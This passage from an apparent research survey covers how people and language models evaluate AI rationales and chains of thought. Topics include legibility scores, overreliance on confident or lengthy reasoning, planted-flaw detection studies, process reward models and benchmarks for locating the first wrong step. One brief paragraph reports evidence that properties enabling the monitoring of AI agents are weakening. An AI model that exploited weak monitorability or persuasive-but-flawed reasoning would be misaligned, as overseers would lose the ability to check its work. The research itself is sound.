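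The models adjusted their writing in the requested direction, but by less than the bands require, and most of the text stayed near the middle of the scale. Five raters with a background in computational linguistics or machine learning read 200 rationales that two of the models had written about whether social media posts were hateful. The raters identified the requested level 23.7% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing among the four levels.

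That figure depends on the models as well as the raters, since nobody could tell the levels apart if the models wrote much the same way for all of them. The raters also saw different posts at each level, which made differences harder to spot than they would have been in four versions of the same explanation.

The requested level made little difference to the other scores. On a four-point scale, average coherence ranged from 2.94 to 3.03 and average informativeness from 2.80 to 2.94. Agreement between raters was too low to draw conclusions from these differences. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.14, and Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.04.

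After reading the rationales, the raters agreed with 78.3% of the models' labels. The two models were right about 51% of the time on this dataset, so if they did no better on the sample, the raters accepted a label the dataset counts as wrong in at least 27% of cases. Hate speech is partly a matter of opinion, so some of those labels may have been defensible. Comparing these raters with a second group that saw only the labels would show how much the rationales persuaded people.

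### Language models as raters

Many researchers now use language models instead of human raters, partly because they cost less. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) puts the cost of judging whether a rationale is properly grounded at $0.60 for three people spending a minute each, compared with $0.017 for GPT-6 Astra. Of the 247 rationales that GPT-6 Astra accepted, a majority of the human raters also accepted 238 (96.4%). But the model rejected 33 of the 271 that the majority accepted. It could serve as a strict first filter, with people checking the rationales it rejects.

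High agreement between human and machine scores needs the same caution as high agreement between people. For *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), human raters scored a model's reasoning about 170 events without knowing which model had written it or how a language model had scored it. On a five-point scale, the human and machine scores differed by 0.42 on average, and over 94% of the human scores were within one point of the machine's. A judge that ignored the texts could come about as close. If people gave half of the texts a 4, a quarter a 3 and a quarter a 5, a judge that gave everything a 4 would be off by only 0.5 on average, and always within one point. Unlike the average difference, a chance-corrected measure would expose that judge.

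Rationales in specialist subjects are harder for language models to judge. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification* (2026) had language models judge whether passages extracted from human rights cases were sufficient to explain the outcome. Llama and Mixtral reached only fair agreement with a legal expert, and Gemma did much worse until it was given examples of the expert's judgements. The study used just 30 documents, so even the fair agreement is uncertain. The models also often disagreed about the same document, while the expert's judgements were stable.

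Language models used as raters can also favor certain kinds of rationales. Hsu and colleagues scored their rationales with TIGERScore, which uses a version of Llama 2 to find errors and deduct points for them. It tended to give higher scores to rationales written for older students, a pattern that the five human raters didn't clearly share. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) cites a comparison across 20 datasets in which agreement between models and human judges varied greatly by dataset. A developer therefore has to check a machine rater against people on the specific task.

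### How legible chains of thought are

Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score chains of thought from 0 to 4 on two criteria. Legibility is whether the user could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the chain contains every step the user would need to reach the answer. They included only correct answers to hard questions, so that a model's confusion on problems it couldn't solve would not lower its score. These are the averages as percentages of the maximum:

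| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

R1's legibility score is near perfect, whereas people's ratings averaged 3.4 out of 5, which would be 60% on the same scale. The questions, answers and rating standards all differed. Emmons and colleagues used a language model as their rater, which doesn't get tired or frustrated, and told it not to penalise long chains or wrong turns. Its scores fell sharply when they tested it on chains with damage such as encoded text, invented languages and missing steps. A high score therefore shows that a chain is in intelligible language, but not that people will find it easy to read.

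Roytburg and colleagues instead judged legibility by how well two small models did when given unfinished chains. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models that wrote the chains, at 81%, but its chains ranked 11th for helping the small models. R1's ranked third. So the same model's chains can be nearly perfect for Gemini, fairly useful to small models and tiresome for people. Across the 12 models, accuracy had a weak negative correlation with this measure of legibility (−0.39), though Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for legibility.

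*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the reader must predict the final answer from part of the chain, without seeing the problem. Hiding the problem prevents the reader from solving it independently, but it also penalises a chain that sensibly leaves out information already in the question.

Most of the models in these measurements date from 2025. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than expected. Their evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of newer systems.

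Even a chain that is easy to read may not reveal which of its steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut chains off before and after each step and let the model continue 50 times from each point. With $V(s)$ as the probability of reaching the original answer from the text $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ as the probability after step $a$ as well, the importance of the step is

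$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In one geometry problem, the model checked for mistakes twice. The first check did not change the probability. The second found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%, although the two checks look equally important on the page.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the steps that had changed the probability by more than ten points. Capable models did better than guessing based on how common such steps are, but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. A model trained for the task came close to that maximum on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but remained far below it on chains that ended in a right one.

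## What people can do after reading a rationale

Readers can like a rationale that doesn't help them, so researchers have to test whether it helps by giving people a task, such as answering the question or finding a mistake, and scoring how well they do. Volunteers in Hong and Roth's simulatability study predicted what a model would answer, but most readers want to know whether an answer is right.

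In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, including an ordinary chain of thought, a plan followed by its solution, and a list of subproblems solved in order. They kept only the problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in every format, then put an error into some of the texts. They measured how well fifty people found the errors and later asked them which format they preferred.

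The most popular format was the plan followed by its solution, which 26% chose. But when a text in that format contained an error, people found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for ordinary chains of thought. Sixteen of the 50 people said that subproblems gave the best support for critical evaluation, more than for any other format. Subproblems also produced the most false alarms on correct texts, at 20.8%, compared with 7.7% for chains of thought. Each person judged only one text per format in this part of the study, so a handful of people could account for the gap in false alarms, but the gap in finding errors is harder to attribute to chance.

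### Comparing people with and without a rationale

A full test of usefulness needs three groups: people who work without AI, people who see only the AI's answer, and people who see the answer with a rationale. Without the answer-only group, researchers could credit the rationale with help that came from the answer.

They also need separate scores for the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Accepting a wrong answer from an AI is called overreliance, and an average can hide it. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of them correctly, and three groups of people get these invented results:

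| What people see | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Questions people get right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 65 |
| Answer only | 60 | 8 | 72 |
| Answer and rationale | 76 | 14 | 82 |

Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question means choosing the right one, so the people with rationales get $76 + 6 = 82$ questions right. The rationales raise accuracy by ten points, but people also accept 14 wrong answers instead of 8. The rationales make them more willing to accept both right answers (from 75% to 95%) and wrong ones (from 40% to 70%).

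Whether this helps overall depends on how often the AI is right. If $p$ is the share of its answers that are right, and $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_W$ are the increases in acceptance of right and wrong answers, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = p\,\Delta_R - (1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

In the example, the average gain is $0.8 \times 0.20 - 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.10$. The same readers would lose five points if the AI were right only half the time, and would break even if it were right 60% of the time. An average gain may therefore depend as much on which questions the researchers chose as on the quality of the rationales. The average also gives every mistake the same weight, although accepting a wrong diagnosis may do far more harm than doubting a right one.

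### An early test of usefulness

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had the same people answer each question before and after reading a rationale. They used StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, because people were not already better than the models on these tasks. Five crowd workers answered each question, and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

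A rationale was "useful" if the human answer changed from wrong to right and "not useful" if it was wrong after reading. If the answer was right both times, the researchers marked the rationale "unsure", because people might not have needed it. These are the results for StrategyQA:

| Model that wrote the rationales | Model's own accuracy (%) | Useful (%) | Not useful (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
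| GPT-3 | 60.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 |
| T5-3B | 56.7 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 |
| T5-Large | 67.0 | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 |

T5-Large was the most accurate model but produced the fewest useful rationales. Across all three models combined, the correctness of an answer had almost no association with the usefulness of its rationale (below 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Similarity to a human-written rationale was an equally poor guide to usefulness. On OpenBookQA, 15.3% of rationales were useful and 54.9% were not.

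The "not useful" category combines people who stayed wrong with people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the rationale, so the three categories don't show whether reading helped overall. On StrategyQA, the overall effect could be anything from a gain of 18 points to a loss of 17. The study also had no group that answered twice without a rationale, so some of the corrections may have come from thinking about the question again.

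A rationale could also count as useful without being true. One model was asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It answered that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The movement took place mainly in the 1920s, but the false date still led people to the right answer, which was yes.

Joshi and colleagues asked people related questions to check whether they had learned something they could reuse. One original question asked whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and its human-written rationale gave their areas as 68 and 85 acres. A related question asked whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Readers can answer both questions from the same facts, but the answer changes from yes to no, so they can't copy the first answer. Useful rationales helped people answer related questions, and unhelpful ones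 misled them.

The researchers then trained a model to write rationales that helped another model answer related questions. With this training, the share of rationales that people found useful rose by only 2%, and the share of misleading ones fell by 4%.

### Bare answers, summaries and full chains of thought

In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues studied newer models with 559 people. Each person solved ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI chat window beside the problem. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI got five of the ten right, and did not tell people which answers were correct.

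One group saw only the AI's answers. A second group saw each answer with a summary of the AI's reasoning. A third saw the full chain of thought first, then had to press a button to reveal the answer.

| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

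Summaries raised trust without improving performance. Full chains raised trust by about as much, but people who saw them solved 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only answers. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, even though the researchers had offered a small bonus for an accurate estimate.

People also rated their confidence in each answer. The chance that someone was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one was 0.59 with either answers only or summaries, and 0.56 with full chains. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give 0.5. People who said they planned and checked their thinking carefully when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. Asking people how carefully they use AI is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their performance.

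The result for full chains is less certain than the result for summaries. GPT-5's full chain of thought isn't available, so the researchers took the full chains from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. The two models solved the same number of problems, but they may have written differently and made different kinds of mistakes. People could also ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have given better replies. These differences don't affect the comparison between summaries and bare answers, because GPT-5 produced both.

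When people who saw full chains described how they had used the AI, 35% said they had relied on it as their main source of answers. One "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 31% used the text to guide their reasoning, and 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. About 10% found the text a burden, and some asked the AI to shorten it. In the summary group, 29% compared the AI's reasoning with their own and 28% relied on it as their main source.

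Someone who copied every answer from the AI would have scored 5, so the full-chain group's average of 5.46 is consistent with its members mostly following the AI. But total scores can't confirm this, because people can get the same total by making different mistakes. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any version of the AI helped.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that interfaces ask people for their own reasoning before showing the AI's. They had hoped that hiding the AI's answer behind a button would have a similar effect, but only a fifth of the people who had to press the button described reasoning for themselves first. An interface may have to require people to write down their own answer before it shows the AI's.

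### Finding planted flaws

LSAT scores measure scrutiny only indirectly. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested scrutiny by planting flaws in chains of thought about moral questions. They chose 400 scenarios, each with a picture and a short description. For each scenario, they wrote one chain that reached the dataset's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and another that reached the opposite one.

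The researchers planted flaws in some of the reasoning chains by removing a necessary step, contradicting an earlier claim or adding a fabricated detail. Each of 800 crowd workers read one chain and said whether its reasoning contained an error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Planted flaw | Said there was an error (%) | Agreement | Trust |
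|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Fabrication | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers did not have to say what the error was, and 15.5% reported one even in a clean text. Some of the 39.4% who reported an error in a text with an omission had therefore probably not noticed the missing step. Omissions are hard to notice because they leave no wrong statement to find, and AI models given the same task also struggled with them. Some readers may reasonably have filled in a step that seemed too obvious to state in a short argument.

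Omissions are also common in practice. Park and colleagues collected chains from six models and had GPT-5.2 check them for errors. It found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of chains, depending on the model. Contradictions and fabrications, which readers caught more often, were less frequent.

### Agreement, trust and tone

Trust and agreement were strongly correlated (0.82). Readers who reported an error tended to give lower ratings for both, but these correlations were weaker (−0.45 for trust and −0.29 for agreement). Readers who missed a planted flaw gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 for clean texts, while those who reported an error gave an average of 1.99. Because everyone answered the question about errors first, saying "yes" may itself have led some readers to give lower ratings.

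The verdict also affected how often people reported errors:

| Planted flaw | Reported an error when the verdict matched the dataset (%) | Reported an error when it did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 27 |
| Omission | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 55 | 82 |
| Fabrication | 51 | 78 |

People reported more errors in every kind of text when the verdict differed from the dataset's. They also tended to disagree with those verdicts, with average agreement below 3 for every kind of text, compared with over 4.6 when the verdict matched. However, they were not clearly better at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning. They reported errors in texts with contradictions 51 points more often than in clean texts when the verdict matched, and 55 points more often when it did not. Disagreeing with the verdict seems mainly to have made people more willing to report errors. Some of those reports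 may have been right even for clean texts, since an argument for a bad verdict can contain a weak step that is not an omission, contradiction or fabrication.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "clearly" and "definitely" or "perhaps" and "might". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while agreement and trust barely changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. These averages appear to include texts without flaws, because they are well below the 58% average for the three kinds of flawed text. A confident tone may therefore reduce false alarms as well as correct reports of errors.

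In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants read answers to factual questions, with rationales that sometimes ended in a sentence about how certain the model was. Participants accepted 96% of answers when that sentence expressed certainty, 84% when it expressed doubt and 91% when there was no such sentence. Trust also rose with expressed certainty and fell with expressed doubt.

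Participants accepted 94% of answers with correct rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones. A flawed rationale can still accompany a correct answer, so the 86% is not necessarily a sign of overreliance. One flawed rationale placed Miami in California but still concluded, correctly, that it is not on the West Coast. A reader who noticed the mistake could reasonably accept the answer and distrust the reasoning, so a study of overreliance has to include wrong answers as well as flawed rationales.

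### Judging which sentences mattered

Someone who reads a reasoning chain carefully may still misunderstand how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people with university degrees to identify which earlier sentence in a chain had influenced a later one. The chains came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B correctly solving simple mathematics problems.

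To find the influences, the researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the later sentence again. Let $S$ be the sentences written so far and $\text{next}(S)$ the sentence that the model writes after the question and $S$. An earlier sentence $c$ influences the next one if

$$\text{next}(S) \neq \text{next}(S \setminus \{c\})$$

Here $S \setminus \{c\}$ is the text $S$ without sentence $c$, and $\neq$ means that the two results differ in meaning. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation could not cause the change. Each of the 50 test questions marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the later sentence. People also saw what the model wrote when the influential sentence was removed.

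Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on a choice, it was right only about 40% of the time. More education or experience with AI made no difference.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and people had to choose the earlier sentence that explained why the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started to write about what it should find first. A more obvious but incorrect choice was the sentence that restates the problem and includes the 60 metres.

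Deleting the restatement probably made no difference because the distance was still in the original question, a redundancy that also complicates other deletion tests. Removing "let me break this down" changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its solution. The 29% shows that people can rarely predict how a deletion will affect a model's next sentence, but they may still be able to follow the arithmetic or spot a mistake in it.

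### Layouts that help people find errors

Changing the layout of a chain of reasoning can make its mistakes easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 125 people checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Each person saw ten solutions in one of four layouts, judged whether each was correct, and identified the faulty step in any they judged incorrect.

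The ordinary layout was a block of text. In the interactive text layout, readers used buttons to move through the solution one step at a time. The code layout turned each step into a line that defined or updated a quantity, and readers could run through the lines like a program. The graph layout showed quantities as boxes joined by the operations that connected them. For a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, a graph could link the width (5 feet) and length (10 feet) to the area (50 square feet). A mistake in converting inches to feet would appear at one link.

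| Layout | Errors found (%) | Average time per solution (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | about 60 |
| Interactive code | 82.5 | about 60 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 57.9 |

People who used the graph found more errors in less time, so extra time doesn't explain their improvement. All three interactive layouts kept the problem visible, listed its main quantities and gave each quantity its own colour. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from these shared features, but even the interactive text layout, which kept the solution in prose, gained seven points over plain text.

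These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Lim and colleagues, whose participants did best with plain chains of thought. Lim and colleagues used different prompts to produce each format, so asking for more elaborate reasoning changed the model's wording and steps along with the structure. Zhou and colleagues kept the underlying reasoning the same and rearranged it to make the steps easier to inspect.

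The conditions made errors easier to find, because people knew that mistakes were likely and 450 of the 500 solutions in the collection contained one. Most users of a good model would see far fewer errors and might check less carefully. Because so few solutions were correct, the study also gives limited evidence about whether the layouts lead people to report errors in correct solutions.

### When a rationale improves decisions

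*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports the clearest benefit, from a randomised experiment with all three groups needed for a full test. Radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases with images. Some worked without AI, some saw only a diagnosis, and others saw either a comparison of several possible diagnoses or a diagnosis with a chain of thought.

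Chains of thought improved diagnostic accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI ($P = 0.001$) and by 7.2% compared with the diagnosis alone ($P = 0.040$). The text therefore helped beyond the answer itself, although the evidence for this is weaker than for the gain over no AI. Chains of thought beat the comparison of possible diagnoses by 9.7%, more than they beat the diagnosis alone, so adding text that listed alternatives did no better than giving only the answer. As in the invented example, average accuracy could rise even if radiologists accepted more mistakes, so a hospital would also need to know how often they followed a wrong diagnosis.

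The radiologists had advantages over the people solving LSAT problems. They were experts, and they could look in the image for any feature that a chain of thought mentioned. Someone solving a logic problem can check an argument only by working through it again, and the AI in the LSAT study was wrong half the time. Fernandes and colleagues propose testing the effect of checking by giving people the same task with and without a quick way to verify the answer, such as a calculator or a search.

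## Locating the faulty step

A reader who rejects an answer may still not know what went wrong. To diagnose the error, researchers split the rationale into steps, label each step as correct, wrong or unsupported, find the first wrong one and name the kind of error. Latcinnik and Berant had only a few words per question to examine when they assigned causes such as missing knowledge, but a chain of thought has many more places where the error could be.

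Here is a chain for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, with a planted error:

1. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides.
2. The square of the third side is $5^2 + 12^2$.
3. $25 + 144 = 196$.
4. $\sqrt{196} = 14$, so the third side is 14 cm.
5. $5 + 12 + 14 = 31$, so the perimeter is 31 cm.

The first error is a false statement in step 3, since the sum is 169. Concluding that the legs must be equal because they meet at a right angle would instead be a bad inference. Treating 12 cm as the longest side would be a misreading of the question, and going straight from the two legs to "the perimeter is 31 cm" would omit a necessary step.

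Suppose detector A reports an error in step 5 because the perimeter should be 30 cm, and detector B reports one in step 3. Both are right that the chain contains an error, but only B has located it. A could have solved the problem itself and compared the answers without reading the other steps. An error is also harder to locate by luck than to detect. A random guess about whether the chain contains an error is right half the time, but a random choice among the five steps and "no error" is right only one time in six.

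To score detectors on many chains, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, combine two rates. One is the share of flawed chains in which the detector names the first wrong step ($a_{\text{flawed}}$), and the other is the share of sound chains that it clears ($a_{\text{sound}}$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\,a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{sound}}}$$

Suppose evaluators A and B each flag nine of ten flawed reasoning chains and accept eight of ten sound ones. They detect errors equally well, but A identifies the faulty step in only three of the flawed chains, while B does so in eight. If the score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed chains whose faulty step is identified and the share of sound chains accepted, A scores 0.44 and B scores 0.80.

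Researchers also need a rule for judging the steps after the first error, and their choice affects how many steps in a chain count as wrong. Step 4, for example, is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by labelling only the first error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) marks as wrong every step that depends on a mistake. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, accepts a later step that only restates an error but rejects one that uses it to reach a conclusion.

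### Step labels and the models trained on them

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to automate diagnosis. It lists nine kinds of error, including missing steps, contradictions and arithmetic mistakes, and introduces automatic scores to detect them. One score measures how close each step is in meaning to the sentences of the problem, and another estimates the probability that two steps contradict each other.

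Golovneva and colleagues measured success with Somers' D, a correlation that equals 1 when a score perfectly separates flawed chains from sound ones. The highest correlations were 0.79 to 1.00 on six datasets with planted errors, but only 0.54 to 0.82 on five datasets where experts had judged chains written by models. Both ranges overstate typical performance because they take the best result across many scores and error types. The 1.00 came from detecting duplicated steps, which is easy for software.

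For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected human labels on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. They mostly saw wrong solutions that the current model had rated highly, because labelling obvious mistakes would have improved the model little.

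The labels train a process reward model, which reads a solution and estimates the probability $p_i$ that each step is correct. The score for a solution of $T$ steps is the probability that all of them are correct:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p_i$$

If the model gives the five triangle steps probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.70, the solution scores about 0.04. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) locates the error at the first step with a probability below 0.5, which here is step 3.

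Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose the best of 100 solutions to questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The process reward model's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. The two models had different training data, but process supervision also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both models were trained on the same solutions.

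Human labels are expensive, so many developers have a model continue from each step several times and label the step by how often it reaches the right answer. This measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. A strong model might continue from $25 + 144 = 196$, correct the mistake and finish with 30 cm, so the false step would get a good label. On *ProcessBench*, a model trained with such labels had an average $F_1$ of 31.5 out of 100, while one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The two models were built on different language models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a manual check of 450 step labels led to 46 corrections.

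*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Ordinary language models can be tested on how well they identify the first wrong step. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9.

### Harder tests of detection and location

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians then labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, which took over 500 hours. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions:

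| Checker | Is any step wrong? (%) | Which step is wrong first? (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 66.8 | 41.8 |

Part of the gap between the columns may come from the prompts, because the language models judged every step for the first column but named a single step for the second. The process reward model in the last row had scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench*, but its $F_1$ on the new problems was 37.3. Weaker checkers tended to mark nearly every step as correct.

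The gap is even wider in physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Eight models, including one of those three, then checked the solutions without seeing the correct answers. Their balanced accuracy at detecting an error averaged 64%, and the best detector, Claude Fable 5, reached 84%. The eight models named the exact first error in only 26% of flawed solutions.

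Giving the checkers the correct answers raised error detection to 80% but error location to only 38%. With those answers, a checker could skip the steps and compare only final answers, as detector A could have done. This would have scored 89% for detection on these solutions without locating any errors.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the checkers a false answer key and said it was correct. When the key matched a flawed solution's conclusion, the checkers flagged the solution 39 percentage points less often than when they had no key. Without a key, checkers had located the error exactly in 177 cases, but they passed the solution in 98 of these when a false key agreed with its conclusion. When a false key contradicted a sound solution, the checkers often invented a mistake, and in 83% of these new reports they blamed a step in the middle instead of the conclusion. Checkers could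 be given a false key by accident, since 16 of the 99 exam questions that the researchers reviewed closely had faulty reference answers.

Some newer methods make the steps easier to check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, then checks each module separately. In one proof, an earlier result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but a later module used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first claim but not the second, and the checker caught the error.

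Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 100 research papers with 109 known errors, and on 16 AI-written proofs with 24 errors marked by experts. The method found more errors than an ordinary model judge at the same precision. They also repeated the check several times and rejected a proof if any run found a fault. This catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

A model's confidence in each step is much less useful for finding the first error. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026), a simple score based on this confidence had an AUROC of about 0.51 for each of three models, barely better than guessing.

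### Whether people agree on the first error

Annotators often disagree about where a chain first goes wrong. In a pilot for the physics study, six people labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Their chosen steps were within one step of each other 64% of the time. The main difficulty was deciding how to treat ideas that a model tried and then abandoned.

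This disagreement only partly explains why the checkers scored just 26%. On the 19 flawed solutions where the human labels, a separate set of AI labels and the final labels all marked the same step, the checkers still found that step only 38% of the time.

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave it the same label, which removed about 30%. Even so, the first three annotators all agreed on just 67% of the remaining flawed solutions for school arithmetic and 48% for the hardest problems. Benchmark scores therefore measure performance on the clearer cases.

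An error may also become noticeable only after the step that caused it. Suppose a chain makes the plausible claim that $n$ must be even, then later derives $n = 7$. A checker that reads forward and stops at the first suspicious line may identify the later step as the error. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore check whether the earlier text supports each step and whether that step supports the next one. If a step passes only the first check, their system splits that part of the chain into smaller steps and checks it again. It then compares possible sources of the error across the whole chain. They report that this method locates errors better than forward checking on mathematical, medical and structured reasoning tasks.

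### Right answers reached through wrong steps

*ProcessBench* also reports how often solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step. The share was 3.5% for GSM8K's school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. Open models from 2024 wrote the solutions, so these rates may not apply to current models.

In the 2026 physics study, 24 of the 154 solutions with right answers (16%) contained an error. Most of these errors did not undermine the argument:

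- Eight were in an abandoned line of thought, or the model corrected them before concluding.
- Seven were side claims that the answer did not need.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer.
- Two left the solution without a valid argument.

In one of the last two cases, the question was whether adding a mute to the bridge of a violin moves its resonance frequency up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency falls because of the added mass, so the model was right by luck. These two cases are about 1% of the right answers, so the 16% figure overstates how often the models were lucky. The lead author had to settle where the error was in 16 of the 24 solutions, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

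Averaging scores across steps can hide a fatal error. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scores each step 1, 0.5 or 0 and calls a chain flawed if its average is below 0.8. If judges give step 3 of the five-step triangle chain a 0 and every other step a 1, the average is exactly 0.8, so the chain passes even though its answer of 31 cm is wrong.

### Errors that a model repairs

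Reasoning models often correct themselves in writing. One model, working out the mass of a chemical group, wrote "16 + 13 = 31?" and then corrected it to 16 + 29 = 45. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps led to which others in 1,260 chains from five models. The models checked a recent step about 19 times per chain, much more often than they checked a complete answer. Of the steps they explicitly corrected, 64% had already been right, and 84% of the new versions were right.

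Lee and colleagues found that only 14.4% of wrong steps in reasoning models' chains led to a wrong answer. Another 79.6% had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach, and 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right. Language models labelled the steps and most of the links. If they missed links, some errors that fed into the answer would have been counted as unlinked, so 79.6% may be too high.

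In a silent repair, the model corrects an error without saying so in its written rationale. In Barez and colleagues' triangle example, the third side changes from 16 to 13. A careful reader can find this without access to the model because the two lines contradict each other, but the text does not show how the model got from one number to the other.

Some of Lee and colleagues' 6.0% may be silent repairs, but silent repairs could also be more common than that, because annotators may miss them. If a model replaces 16 with 13 without comment, the annotators may find no link between the wrong line and the answer and count the error as unused.

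### Using flaws to predict a wrong answer

When the correct answer isn't available, flaws in a rationale can alert a user that the model's answer may be wrong. Ye and Durrett (2022) tested this in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. They called an explanation factual if it matched the text the model had been given, and consistent if it supported the model's answer.

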